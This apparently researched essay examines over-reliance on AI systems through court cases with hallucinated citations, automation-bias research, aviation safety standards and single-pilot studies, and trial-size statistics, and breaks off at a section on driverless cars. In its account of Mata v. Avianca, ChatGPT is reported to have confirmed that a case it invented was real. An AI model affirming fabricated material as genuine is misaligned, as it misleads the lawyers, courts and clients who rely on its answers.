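# Over-reliance on AI systems before they are shown to be ready, and how to judge readiness

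## How people come to depend on a system before it has been tested

Over-reliance on an AI system means acting on its output more than its performance on that task justifies. It often begins before anyone has measured that performance. People try a system, find the first results good and build their work around it. A system is ready for a stated use when evidence suited to that use shows it is good enough to rely on. Psychologists who studied aircraft and industrial plants developed many of the ideas behind judging readiness decades before chatbots existed. Recent court cases provide an unusually well-documented series of failures.

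A chatbot such as ChatGPT composes plausible text, and when a lawyer asks it for legal precedents, it can cite a decision that no court ever issued, with a convincing name and reference number. These inventions are called hallucinations. In Mata v. Avianca, a 2023 New York case, a lawyer asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases it had supplied was real, and it said yes. The judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000, according to the *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026), a list of US orders published by the legal-software vendor Vaquill.

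The researcher Damien Charlotin has kept a public database of court cases involving AI hallucinations in legal filings since 2025. He had identified 2,334 cases worldwide by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Eleven months earlier the count was 712, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). The pace slowed during 2026, with 462 cases logged in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools, and he thinks the total is not large, all things considered.

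He may well be right on both points, but we can't tell from the count. With a few exceptions, Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes only decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. It leaves out invented citations that nobody noticed, and nobody knows how many filings drew on a chatbot. The count would fall if the tools invented less, but also if the remaining errors were harder to spot.

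One of these cases ended on 24 November 2026, when the Ohio Supreme Court indefinitely suspended a Cleveland attorney. *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (Court News Ohio, 2026) reports that she was suing the city of Cleveland in federal court and filed a brief in 2025. About two weeks later, the city told the court that four of the cases cited in it did not exist. The judge could not find them either and ordered her to produce copies. She sent 1,395 pages of case law that did not include the four cases. At a contempt hearing she offered three other decisions instead, and she confirmed that she had used AI to draft the brief only when the judge asked. The court fined her $7,500 and found that she had also misrepresented seven other cases. The suspension was also based on considerable other misconduct, including neglect of a client who later won a $625,000 malpractice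 judgment, so it is a poor guide to the usual penalty for citing invented cases. A search with standard research tools would have shown her that the four cases did not exist before she filed the brief.

In the California appeal Noland v. Land of the Free, a lawyer used ChatGPT to "enhance" his drafts and then ran the results through Claude, Gemini and Grok to look for errors, as Mixon recounts in *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction*. He did not read the enhanced briefs himself. Of the 23 case quotations in the opening brief, 21 were fabricated, and the court ordered him to pay $10,000. It also refused to award the other side its legal fees. WisBlawg (2025), a University of Wisconsin law blog, points out that opposing counsel had failed to detect the fake citations.

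Scientists also rely on AI output without checking it. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Yin (2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 citations were invented in 2025 alone. Journals and preprint sites caught only a fraction of them. Citations are among the easiest AI outputs to check, since anyone with a library login can look one up in a minute or two. Checking a diagnosis or a thousand lines of code takes far longer.

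### The terms

A traveller who has only ever tried a translation app on menus is over-relying on it if they let it word a message about a drug allergy. The opposite error, under-reliance, is ignoring or rejecting a system's output when following it would give better results. A driver who dismisses a navigation app's detour and then sits in a traffic jam for an hour is under-relying on the app. Both errors are judged by performance on the task. If a system errs one time in a hundred on a job where the alternative errs one time in twenty, a person who follows it is not over-relying on it, even when it turns out to be wrong.

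Automation complacency is monitoring an automated system too little to notice when it fails. For example, an office worker whose spam filter has always worked stops opening the spam folder and misses a client's email for a week. Automation bias is following a system's wrong advice, or missing a problem because the system did not flag it. Psychologists call the first a commission error and the second an omission error. A writer using a spell-checker makes a commission error by accepting a change that misspells a colleague's surname, and an omission error by leaving "form" where "from" should be because the spell-checker did not underline it. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the experiments and concluded that complacency and bias overlap and affect experts as well as novices.

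Skill loss, also called deskilling, is a decline in what people can do unaided after a system takes over a task they used to do themselves. After ten years of following turn-by-turn directions, many drivers would struggle to cross their own city without their phone.

### How reliance feeds on itself

A new system is usually right, so a person who checks every answer mostly confirms correct ones. Checking starts to feel like a waste of time, so the person does less of it and finds fewer errors. The system then seems to have improved, so the person trusts it more and checks even less. Meanwhile, the person does the underlying task less often and gets worse at recognising bad answers. Less checking and weaker skills both make the next failure more likely to go unnoticed.

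Suppose a system produces N outputs with an error rate of e, and a person checks a share c of the outputs and recognises a share d of the errors in those. The person catches N × e × c × d errors, and the other N × e × (1 − c × d) get through.

| For 1,000 outputs | At the start | A year later | A year later, with half the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in the output | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Share of outputs checked | 100% | 20% | 20% |
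| Share of errors recognised on checking | 90% | 70% | 70% |
| Errors caught | 18 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| Errors that get through | 2 | 17.2 | 8.6 |

In the second column, the system has not changed, but the person finds about three errors instead of eighteen. Dividing errors found by outputs checked would show that most of this drop comes from checking less. The rate per thousand checked falls only from 18 to 14, because the person's skill has faded. Few people keep such a tally. The last column bears on Charlotin's explanation for the falling court figures. It shows that even if a better model makes half as many errors, more than four times as many can get through as when the old model was new and people still read everything.

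People don't have to be lazy for this to happen. Checking takes time, and it is sensible to check a reliable system less. The mistake is to check less because the system's errors happened to go unnoticed. Pressure from other work makes this worse. In the experiments that Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed, operators became complacent when other tasks competed for their attention. This may partly explain why Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, found overwhelmingly solo practitioners and small firms in a sample of 114 court cases involving lawyers. But large firms also have more people to catch an error before it leaves the firm, so we can't tell from the sample how much each explanation contributes.

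The loop is weaker where errors are obvious. When a program crashes, the programmer notices without deliberately checking and adjusts their trust. In litigation, an opponent or a judge may catch the error, but only after the lawyer has signed and filed the brief, and Noland's opponents missed the problem altogether. In Withers v. City of Aberdeen, a dispute that a Mississippi federal court dealt with in June 2026, both sides had cited hallucinated cases.

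### Bainbridge, Parasuraman and Riley, Lee and See

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper on process plants and flight decks, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate because they regard the human operator as unreliable. They then leave that operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate, along with monitoring the machine and taking over when it fails.

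People are bad at monitoring automated systems. Bainbridge cited vigilance research in which even motivated people could not pay effective attention for more than about half an hour when very little was happening. If engineers installed a computer because it makes better or faster decisions than a person, the person cannot check those decisions as they happen. They can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and a false legal citation can look acceptable if it is well formed.

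Operators who take over from an automated system when something goes wrong need more skill than routine operation requires, but they have had less practice and first need time to work out what state the plant is in. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs human intervention, may need the greatest investment in training people. Bainbridge also saw that the first operators of an automated plant had once run it by hand, and that designers were relying on skills later recruits would never acquire. The same worry applies to law firms. A lawyer who has spent twenty years reading cases may sense that a quotation is too convenient, but it is not obvious how someone who learned to write briefs with a chatbot would develop that sense.

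*Humans and Automation* (1997), by Parasuraman and Victor Riley, defines four terms for how people use automation and what goes wrong. "Use" is voluntarily switching automation on or off. "Misuse" is over-reliance, which leads to failures of monitoring and biased decisions. "Disuse" is neglecting automation that would have helped, and Parasuraman and Riley attributed much of it to frequent false alarms. "Abuse" is when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on the people who must work with it.

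That last term puts part of the responsibility on people other than the person using the system. If a managing partner brings in a chatbot to draft briefs and doubles every lawyer's caseload as a result, the partner has made proper checking impossible, whatever the office policy requires. Courts have so far looked mainly at who signed the filings. According to Vaquill's summary of Withers, the judge disqualified and fined even the local lawyers, who had neither drafted nor reviewed the filings.

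In *Trust in Automation* (2004), John Lee and Katrina See defined trust as an attitude, roughly the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Trust guides reliance most strongly when a system is too complicated to understand fully. Lee and See wanted trust to match what the system can do, which they called calibration. They also described resolution, which is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. With poor resolution, a person trusts a system that fails one time in ten about as much as one that fails one time in a thousand. Another property, specificity, is high when trust attaches to a particular function or moment and low when it spreads over the whole system. A lawyer with highly specific trust might let a chatbot tighten a paragraph but not change the quotation in it.

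If nobody has measured how often a system fails at a task, a user's trust in it can be calibrated to its performance only by luck.

### Why readiness belongs to a use

A model can be ready for one use and not for another. The lawyer in Noland asked ChatGPT to improve the prose of his appellate brief, and the result contained false quotations. The same request might have been harmless for a cover letter. A description of the intended use therefore has to specify the task, the conditions, the users and how much people will check the output. A change in any one of these can invalidate the case for relying on the system.

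AI products built for a profession also make mistakes. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites tests published in 2025 by Magesh and colleagues, in which specialist legal research tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. One lawyer in Charlotin's database, who had to answer for a made-up case, told the court that the vendor had marketed its tool as offering "hallucination-free legal citations". Marketing claims like this don't specify a particular use or give a failure rate.

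Whether a tool is ready depends as much on who uses it as on the task. By Vaquill's count, about 885 of the US decisions on Charlotin's list in October 2026 involved people representing themselves, and about 587 involved a lawyer. Many people without a lawyer lack a legal database to check that a case exists, or the training to tell whether a real case supports their point. A tool could be ready for someone who can make both checks but not for someone who can't make either.

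How much checking is done is the easiest part to get wrong, because people write it into a policy and then assume it happens. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a Delaware lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and was piloting an AI search tool that the firm had not approved for general use. He used it on a live brief, left the citation check to a junior attorney and a paralegal, and filed without verifying the authorities himself. The cases were real, but the brief contained fabricated quotations. His first correction removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate descriptions in place. The firm had a policy requiring experienced review, and more than 200 employees had completed its AI ethics training. Because of those safeguards, the judge spared the firm and ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500 himself. Testing the tool alone would have missed part of this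 failure, because everyone assumed that someone else had done the review.

In *The AI Danger In the Making* (2026), the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), a professional body for people who study how humans work with machines, urges the US Congress to prohibit AI in critical applications such as defence, aviation and healthcare unless developers have tested it in its context of use. That testing should include how well the AI supports the people who must detect its errors. HFES also warns that sustained reliance on AI can erode the skills those people need to step in.

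The case for testing is strong, but banning a system until the tests are complete can also do harm. How much depends on how well the task is done without it. Suppose the existing method goes wrong in 50 cases out of 1,000, and people working with a new system would go wrong in 30. An office that handles 1,000 cases a month would then make 20 avoidable errors for every month it waits. For a tenant facing eviction without a lawyer, the realistic alternative to a chatbot may be no help at all. Delay is justified only if somebody uses the time to find out whether the system is better or worse than the existing alternative.

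Delaying a decision about whether to adopt AI doesn't stop people from using it. In Gallup's surveys, the share of US employees who used AI at work at least a few times a year rose from 21% in 2023 to 45% in the third quarter of 2025, when 10% used it daily. While an organisation puts off its decision, its staff often use AI that it hasn't tested and form their own habits of trusting and checking it.

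To judge readiness, an organisation first defines the use and the standard the system must meet, then measures how often and how badly the system fails to meet it. Next, it tests whether supervisors notice failures, how well people and the AI perform together, and what people can still do without the AI. If the results are satisfactory, the organisation introduces the system in stages, having decided beforehand what would make it withdraw the system.

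## Defining what the system will be relied on for and the standard it must meet

A housing-advice charity that plans to "use AI to help caseworkers answer tenants" can't find out whether its chatbot is ready, because nearly any result would fit the plan. The charity first has to describe the intended use in enough detail that two people looking at the same results would agree on whether the chatbot had passed. For this imaginary charity, a testable statement might look like this:

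| Part of the statement | What the charity writes |
|---|---|
| Task | Draft replies to emails about repairs and deposits. Emails that mention eviction go straight to a caseworker, without a draft. |
| Conditions | Emails in English about rented homes in England |
| Users | Caseworkers with at least six months' experience |
| Human checking | A caseworker reads every draft and opens every legal source it cites before sending the reply |
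| Comparator | Replies that the same caseworkers write without the chatbot |
| Tolerable rate of each harm | Confusing reply: 1 in 20. Advice that costs the tenant money: 1 in 500. Advice that costs the tenant their home: 1 in 50,000. |

Excluding evictions is harder than it looks because tenants don't label their emails by topic. A message about damp may mention in its last sentence that the landlord wants the family out by Friday. The test should include some emails like that, and the charity should count any draft the chatbot writes in reply to them as a failure, however good the advice.

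The line on checking is a prediction about what caseworkers will do in a busy week. A caseworker who sends 60 replies in a seven-hour day has seven minutes per reply to read the email, read the draft and open the sources. If that isn't long enough, the charity should either lower the workload or test the chatbot with the hastier checking that caseworkers will do in practice.

Tolerable error rates are easier to judge as counts. A charity that sends 10,000 replies a year has agreed to 500 that confuse a tenant, 20 that cost a tenant money, and one every five years that leads to a tenant losing their home. A trustee may well object to the last figure, and it is better to have that argument before the launch. Settling it would require knowing how often the caseworkers' own advice leads to someone losing their home, which the charity may never have counted.

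### Lower rates for worse harms

When engineers design an airliner, they list the ways each system could fail and sort them by how severe the effects would be. European and US certification guidance limits how likely each failure may be, and the limit becomes a hundred times stricter with each step up in severity.

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest tolerable rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
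| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort for passengers | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins, serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

The figure of one failure per billion flight hours comes from rough arithmetic. Airliners had suffered about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of those, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft might have a hundred different ways to fail catastrophically and divided the allowance equally among them, which gives one per billion hours for each type of failure. The total for the whole aircraft can therefore be a hundred times higher. No test programme could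 run long enough to demonstrate such a low rate directly, so engineers have to argue from the design that the aircraft meets it.

The number of people at risk matters too. For commercial passenger flights at night or on instruments, EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, allows a single pilot only in turboprops with nine or fewer passenger seats. A large airliner may carry ten to a hundred times as many people as a small aircraft. *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025), a study of single-pilot operations, gives this as one of the main reasons large aircraft must have two pilots.

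The calculation can include human checking. Aviation doctors use the 1% rule to decide how much risk of sudden illness is acceptable in an airline pilot. A pilot with a 1% chance of becoming incapacitated in a year has roughly a one-in-a-million chance in any hour. The rule assumes that about a tenth of a short flight is spent close enough to the ground for a slow handover to cause a crash, and that the other pilot would fail to save the aircraft one time in a hundred. Multiplying the three figures gives a one-in-a-billion chance per hour of a crash caused by incapacitation. Without the other pilot, the chance would be one in 10 million.

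An organisation without a century of accident records can copy this method but not the numbers. If the tolerable rate of each kind of harm falls in proportion as the loss grows, each kind adds the same amount to the average loss. Most people would want the rate to fall faster than that for harms that can't be put right, such as a death or a lost home.

### Which comparator to choose

Suppose caseworkers give wrong advice in 50 replies out of 1,000 on their own and in 30 with the chatbot, while the charity's best caseworkers give it in 20 without the chatbot. The chatbot passes if the standard is current practice. There is a good case for this standard, since tenants get better advice than they otherwise would. But "current practice" has to mean what would happen without the system. If the charity has time to answer only half its emails, the chatbot's replies to the other half should be compared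 with no reply, or with whatever the tenant finds online.

The chatbot fails if it has to match the best caseworkers. That standard is fair if tenants could otherwise get help that good, for example because the chatbot would replace those caseworkers, or because a week's training would bring the other caseworkers up to their level. If not, the charity would be rejecting the chatbot for falling short of a service the charity doesn't offer.

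A cautious charity might want the chatbot to beat the caseworkers by a margin, say by making no more than half the current errors. The limit would then be 25, and the chatbot, with a measured 30, would narrowly fail. A margin helps because the true figure might be 40 if the test was small. Also, caseworkers make different mistakes from one another, whereas a chatbot that misreads the rules on deposits may give the same wrong answer to every tenant who asks. And after a few years of using the chatbot, caseworkers may no longer be able to write replies themselves. The drawback of a margin is that people go on making errors at the current rate while the charity waits for a better system.

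Current practice is a sensible default standard when mistakes are easy to correct and staff could return to the old way of working next week. The harder it would be to go back, the larger the system's margin over current practice should be. The comparison should also cover each kind of harm separately. If the 30 wrong replies include three that led to someone losing their home, and the 50 included only one, the lower total isn't much of an improvement.

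### When checking pays

Checking takes time that people could spend on something else. On average, a check is worth making if

chance of an error × share of errors the check catches × loss from an uncaught error > cost of the check.

Suppose a company uses an AI system to summarise contracts. Each summary has a 2% chance of a serious error, an uncaught error costs the company $5,000, and having a paralegal check a summary costs $20.

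| Average per summary | No check | Careful check | Careless check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of errors caught | 0% | 60% | 10% |
| Loss avoided | $0 | $60 | $10 |
| Loss that remains | $100 | $40 | $90 |
| Cost of checking | $0 | $20 | $20 |
| Total cost | $100 | $60 | $110 |

The careless check costs more than it saves, so a manager might reasonably cancel it. That would save the company $20 per summary, but it would still lose $100 per summary to errors. It would do better to find out why the paralegals catch so few errors. They may have too many summaries to get through, or no easy way to find the relevant clause. At these prices, any check that catches more than 20% of the errors pays for itself. If the company can't get the check to catch that many, it should ask whether having people write the summaries would be cheaper.

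The rule also shows when less checking is reasonable. With the same loss and cost, a careful check costs more than it saves once the error rate falls below about 1 in 150. For a contract where an error would cost $500,000, the threshold is 1 in 15,000. A statement of intended use can therefore require a check of every large contract and only a sample of the small ones.

The share of errors caught is the hardest of these numbers to guess, so the company would have to measure it, for instance by planting known errors. A very cheap check may catch little, as the Noland lawyer's use of other chatbots did. The loss is also easy to underestimate. A company that counts only its own losses will check too little when most of the harm falls on its customers. Because the rule uses averages, it treats one loss of $5 million like a thousand losses of $5,000. If a single failure could ruin the company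 or kill someone, the limits based on severity should come first.

### Airliners with one pilot at the controls

Aircraft manufacturers proposed that one pilot could fly alone during the cruise, the long middle part of a flight, while the other slept. EASA calls this extended minimum-crew operations. Airlines now carry extra pilots on long flights so that crew members can take turns to rest, and the proposal was meant to reduce the number needed. EASA's standard was that flights should be at least as safe as they are with today's crews. The Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre led a study, completed in 2025, of whether the proposal could meet that standard.

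Under the manufacturers' conditions of use, one pilot would fly alone only with the autopilot on and when the crew knew of no fault, bad weather or airspace problem that might need both pilots. If that changed, the lone pilot would wake the other. The researchers assumed that one pilot would be alone for up to 150 minutes, including the time the other needed to wake up properly and take over. European guidance already allows one pilot to nap for up to 45 minutes while the other flies, so the baseline for comparison isn't quite two alert pilots, and some of the risks already exist for shorter periods.

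Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, examined about two dozen scenarios, grouped by whether the crew has to manage coordination, the aircraft's movement, its flight path or emergencies. For each, they compared what two pilots do now with what a lone pilot and a newly woken colleague would have to do. For example, if the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, people typically have 15 to 30 seconds before they can no longer act usefully. A sleeping pilot would have to wake up, realise what was happening and put on an oxygen mask in that time, and Zon and Roelen could not say whether this was feasible. This method is good for finding hazards, but it does not show how often they would occur.

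#### The simulator experiments and the survey

In *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, Niedermeier and Buch (2025) gave nine crews two emergencies each in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich. In one, a passenger fell ill, seemed to recover and then had a heart attack. In the other, two hydraulic systems failed over the North Atlantic. The pilot in command was always the one resting, but waited elsewhere in the building and did not sleep.

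In eight of the 18 runs, the lone pilot began diverting to another airport before the commander was back on duty, and in four of those the crew later changed the destination. One pilot had headed for Lisbon without noticing that the airport was closed because of strong winds, and realised only when the two pilots went through the decision together. Not every change corrected an error, since the choice between two distant airports can be a matter of judgement. Another pilot accidentally switched off the autopilot just after the first hydraulic failure, and noticed because a second warning went off.

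The experiment also showed that the wording of a condition affects when pilots call for help. The instructions for the hydraulic failure were clear, and all nine pilots called their colleague after the first warning. But nobody had defined when a sick passenger was reason enough to call. Four pilots called after the first or second message from the cabin, and five waited until a doctor on board asked for an immediate landing. Some said they were reluctant to wake a captain without good reason.

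The procedure barred the returning pilot from acting or helping with decisions for 15 minutes, to allow for sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking. Five of the nine broke this rule in the medical emergency and six in the hydraulic failure. Several told the researchers the rule felt artificial and would not work on a real flight. A safety case that depended on this rule would therefore be weak, even if 15 minutes were the right length.

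Pilots did sleep in the second experiment, which Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier (2025) report in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia” and Task 6*. The researchers hoped to recruit ten crews for their Airbus A320 simulator but found only five. The pilots arrived at three in the morning after about three and a half hours' sleep. For three crews, the researchers interrupted the rest period after 67 minutes and started a simulated engine fire three minutes later. The other two crews had the full rest period and faced the fire 40 minutes after it ended.

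Both groups took about a minute to press the engine's fire button, so the woken pilots did not noticeably delay the most urgent steps. But one woken pilot judged himself unfit to act, and his colleague had to do both jobs and check his own work. Four out of five of the pilots who had stayed awake also reported high levels of fatigue while flying alone, and several believed they had briefly nodded off.

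The experiments are evidence of what can go wrong, but neither included crews who stayed together for the whole flight. We therefore can't tell how many of these mistakes two pilots would also have made, or how much of the fatigue came from being alone rather than from getting up in the middle of the night.

The survey was much larger, with 6,300 responses from European pilots in late 2023 (Roelen, Simons and colleagues, 2024, *Report on pilot incapacitation management*). Fatigue was the most common type of incapacitation or impairment pilots described, appearing in 39% of the 4,161 usable answers. On average, they reported having to take over from a totally incapacitated colleague about once in every 10,000 flight hours.

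The survey's rate is more than 200 times the rate in an earlier study that Roelen and colleagues cite, which found at most 0.45 medical incapacitations per million flight hours. The two studies probably counted different things, since many pilots in the survey counted exhaustion as incapacitation. The survey also relied on memory, and pilots with a bad experience may have been more likely to respond. A regulator would have to decide whether a pilot who falls asleep counts as incapacitated before it could set a tolerable rate.

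#### What the researchers concluded

Pilots routinely check each other's decisions. Zon and Roelen found no technology or procedure that could fully replace these checks when one pilot is asleep. Software could check some predictable tasks, but the pilot who is awake would have to check their own work on the rest.

Incapacitation was a harder problem. In a 1971 simulation, pilots took an average of 90 seconds to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated, and Zon and Roelen wanted a monitoring system to be as fast. Software that looks for odd control inputs has little data to use during the cruise, when a healthy pilot may make no control inputs for long periods. Cabin crew could check the cockpit every 15 minutes, but that might be too late, and many cargo flights have no cabin crew.

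Roelen and van Droogenbroeck report US accident data from the 1980s that show how a second pilot can prevent deaths. Thirty-two incapacitations on charter and similar flights led to 32 deaths, all on flights with a single pilot. In all 51 incapacitations on scheduled airline flights, the other pilot recovered the aircraft safely. The comparison probably overstates the risk of the manufacturers' proposal, because those single pilots had no colleague on board to wake and flew with much older automation.

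The manufacturers told the researchers that their aircraft would monitor the pilot, but gave no details of the equipment, how well it detected incapacitation, or the systems that would help the two pilots hand over to each other. Zon and Roelen therefore could not estimate how well any of this would work. They concluded that they could not currently demonstrate equivalent safety, and named the detection of incapacitation, cross-checking and sleep inertia as the main problems. EASA reached the same conclusion, "with the current cockpit design taken as a reference", and added fatigue and pilots' need for toilet breaks to the list.

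This finding is weaker than showing that the proposal is unsafe, but it was enough for EASA not to go ahead, because the proposal needed evidence that it met the standard. If missing details had counted in the manufacturers' favour, they would have had a reason to disclose as little as possible.

#### The dispute and what has happened since

According to Zon and Roelen, manufacturers argue that cockpits are already automated enough for one pilot to manage long stretches of the cruise, and that new equipment, procedures and training would compensate for the absence of the second pilot. The experiments give this some support. Crews in the A350 simulator said that the aircraft's automation made the double hydraulic failure manageable, though some added that it would have been much harder in an older Airbus. The manufacturers can also fairly object that the researchers tested today's cockpits,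 while the proposal depends on future ones, but the way to answer that objection is to build the new cockpit and test it.

Pilots' unions welcomed the result. Their international federation, IFALPA, called it a "clear validation" of their concerns but "not a final verdict", according to Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*. Simons (2025), a co-author of the survey report, argued in a medical journal that it could be catastrophic if a lone pilot suddenly lost consciousness and the sleeping pilot did not wake in time. He thought the idea could go ahead only with reliable monitoring and automation that kept the aircraft safe until the sleeping pilot woke.

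The International Transport Workers' Federation goes further in *Safety Starts With 2*, which describes any attempt to reduce the number of pilots as "cost-cutting sold as innovation" and demands at least two at every stage of every flight. No test result could satisfy that demand, because it sets a number of pilots rather than a level of safety. Both sides have money at stake, since manufacturers want to sell aircraft that need fewer pilots and unions want to protect their members' jobs. That is a good reason to agree on the comparator before the results come in.

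EASA has not ruled the idea out. It had already written in its January 2025 safety plan that cockpits would have to change first (Gilbert, *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations*). The agency now wants manufacturers to develop a "smart cockpit" that reduces workload and monitors the crew's alertness, and to prove its benefits on flights that still have two pilots. This would produce evidence about the equipment while a second pilot was still there to catch its failures. By September 2026, EASA was also moving towards specific requirements for AI in different areas of aviation (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*).

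A new survey has raised doubts about using a two-pilot crew as the comparator. According to *Fatigue des pilotes européens, l'alerte des cockpits* (Brémont, 2026), nearly three-quarters of some 7,200 European pilots said they had briefly fallen asleep in the cockpit at least once in the previous four weeks. Tired pilots may have been more likely to respond, so the true share could be lower. A manufacturer could argue that two exhausted pilots are a weaker safeguard than EASA's standard implies, and that planned sleep would help. A union could reply that when a pilot nods off today, a colleague is usually awake in the next seat.

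## Working out how much trial running is enough

Once an organisation has set a tolerable failure rate, it has to work out how many trial cases would show that the system meets it. Intuition is a poor guide to that number. Suppose the housing charity tries its chatbot on 20 emails and finds nothing wrong with the drafts. A chatbot that gave costly advice in one reply out of 20, which is 25 times the charity's limit, would still pass that trial 36% of the time.

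### The rule of three

Let p be the chance that a system fails on any one case. If the cases are independent, so that a failure on one makes a failure on the next neither more nor less likely, the chance of getting through n cases without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper confidence bound is the value of p that brings this chance down to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is very close to −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It means a faultless trial is long enough if a system right at the limit would have failed three times in it on average.

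It therefore takes about 300 faultless cases, or 299 by the exact formula, to support a claim that the error rate is below 1%. To show that confusing replies are below its limit of 1 in 20, the charity needs 59 faultless drafts. For advice that costs a tenant money, the limit is 1 in 500 and the charity needs about 1,500. For advice that makes a tenant lose their home, the limit is 1 in 50,000 and it needs about 150,000, which would take 15 years at 10,000 replies a year.

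The 95% measures how reliable the trial is, not how reliable the chatbot is. If a hundred charities each tested a chatbot that failed exactly 1% of the time, about five of them would see 299 clean drafts and wrongly conclude that their chatbot failed less often than that. A charity that can't accept this risk could ask for 99% confidence, which takes 459 cases. At 50% confidence, 69 cases are enough, but about half of the chatbots that fail 1% of the time would pass.

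A system can still pass after a failure during the trial, but the trial has to be longer. After k failures, the upper bound on the failure probability p is the value at which a trial would produce k or fewer failures only 5% of the time.

| Failures in the trial | Average number of failures for a system right at the limit | Cases needed to support an error rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 299 |
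| 1 | 4.7 | 473 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 628 |
| 3 | 7.8 | 773 |

It is often better to allow some failures, because a short trial that allows none rejects many good systems. A chatbot that makes an error once in 400 drafts has a quarter of the error rate that a 1% limit permits, yet it has only a 47% chance of completing 299 drafts without an error. It has an 87% chance of completing 773 drafts with three errors or fewer. The charity should choose a row before it starts. If it begins with the top row and moves down whenever the chatbot makes an error, a bad chatbot gets several chances to pass, and the true risk of accepting it is higher than 5%.

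### Why testing can't show one failure in a billion hours

The rule of three requires 3 billion hours without a catastrophic failure to show that a system meets the airliner standard of one such failure per billion flight hours. That would take one machine about 340,000 years, or a thousand machines running at the same time about 340 years.

Engineers have looked for ways round this. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli examined the main candidates and found that none came close to working.

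One idea is to fix each bug as it appears, plot how fast the failure rate falls, and extend the line. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment with six programs. One program failed on 98% of inputs after programmers removed its first bug, and on fewer than 0.08% after they removed six. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, and finding the last of those would take about another 340,000 years. For the other five programs the figure ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years, and nobody can check that the trend would hold for that long.

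Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let the majority decide. If each version fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. For a very reliable system, a modest amount of testing can't show whether the versions fail independently. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. Independent versions would fail together about once in 10 billion hours, but the true rate might be once in 10 million. A century of testing would probably turn up no shared failure in either case.

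Running the tests faster than real life helps more. Butler and Finelli calculated that engineers could test a program to the billion-to-one standard in 16 months if it received one input a day and handled it in a tenth of a second. A flight-control system takes in ten or more inputs a second, so its tests can't be shortened this much. Butler and Finelli also pointed out that somebody has to work out whether each answer is right. With a chatbot, this checking limits how fast testing can go. Software could produce 150,000 draft replies quickly, but a caseworker who spent seven minutes judging each one would need about ten years.

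Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached the same conclusion with a different argument in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They asked what a person should believe after watching a system run for t hours without failing. If that person initially treated every failure rate as equally plausible, the chance that the system runs for another s hours without failing is t/(t + s). On this assumption, a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. To be confident about a billion hours, an engineer needs either billions of hours of testing or very strong reasons to trust the system before testing begins.

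Those reasons must come from outside the trial. Mathematicians can sometimes prove that a program does what its specification requires. In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler argue that this is feasible only if engineers design the system to suit such proofs. A proof also can't show that the specification itself is right. Engineers can specify a routine that moves a rudder, but nobody has written a complete specification for good housing advice. Developers also point to how carefully they wrote the software and to the record of similar systems. They may set all of this out in a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Littlewood and Strigini thought that combining such evidence could justify stronger claims than testing alone, though still nowhere near one in a billion.

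Aircraft software may be as reliable as the standard demands, and neither paper showed otherwise, but nobody can measure that reliability before the aircraft enters service. That left Butler and Finelli with two options, accepting a standard low enough to test or giving up on measurement, and they found neither "very appealing".

An organisation with a less extreme target can sometimes split it into parts that it can test. If the charity's caseworkers catch nine out of ten drafts that would lead to a tenant losing their home, the limit for such drafts from the chatbot is 1 in 5,000, which cuts the trial from 150,000 drafts to 15,000. To test the caseworkers' catch rate, the charity could plant 29 such errors and see whether they catch every one. But the chatbot and the caseworkers may fail on the same drafts, which is the problem Knight and Leveson found. The chatbot may give wrong advice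 where the law is confusing, and a tired caseworker may get it wrong there too. Multiplying the two rates is safe only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the chatbot's own.

### How far a driverless car has to drive

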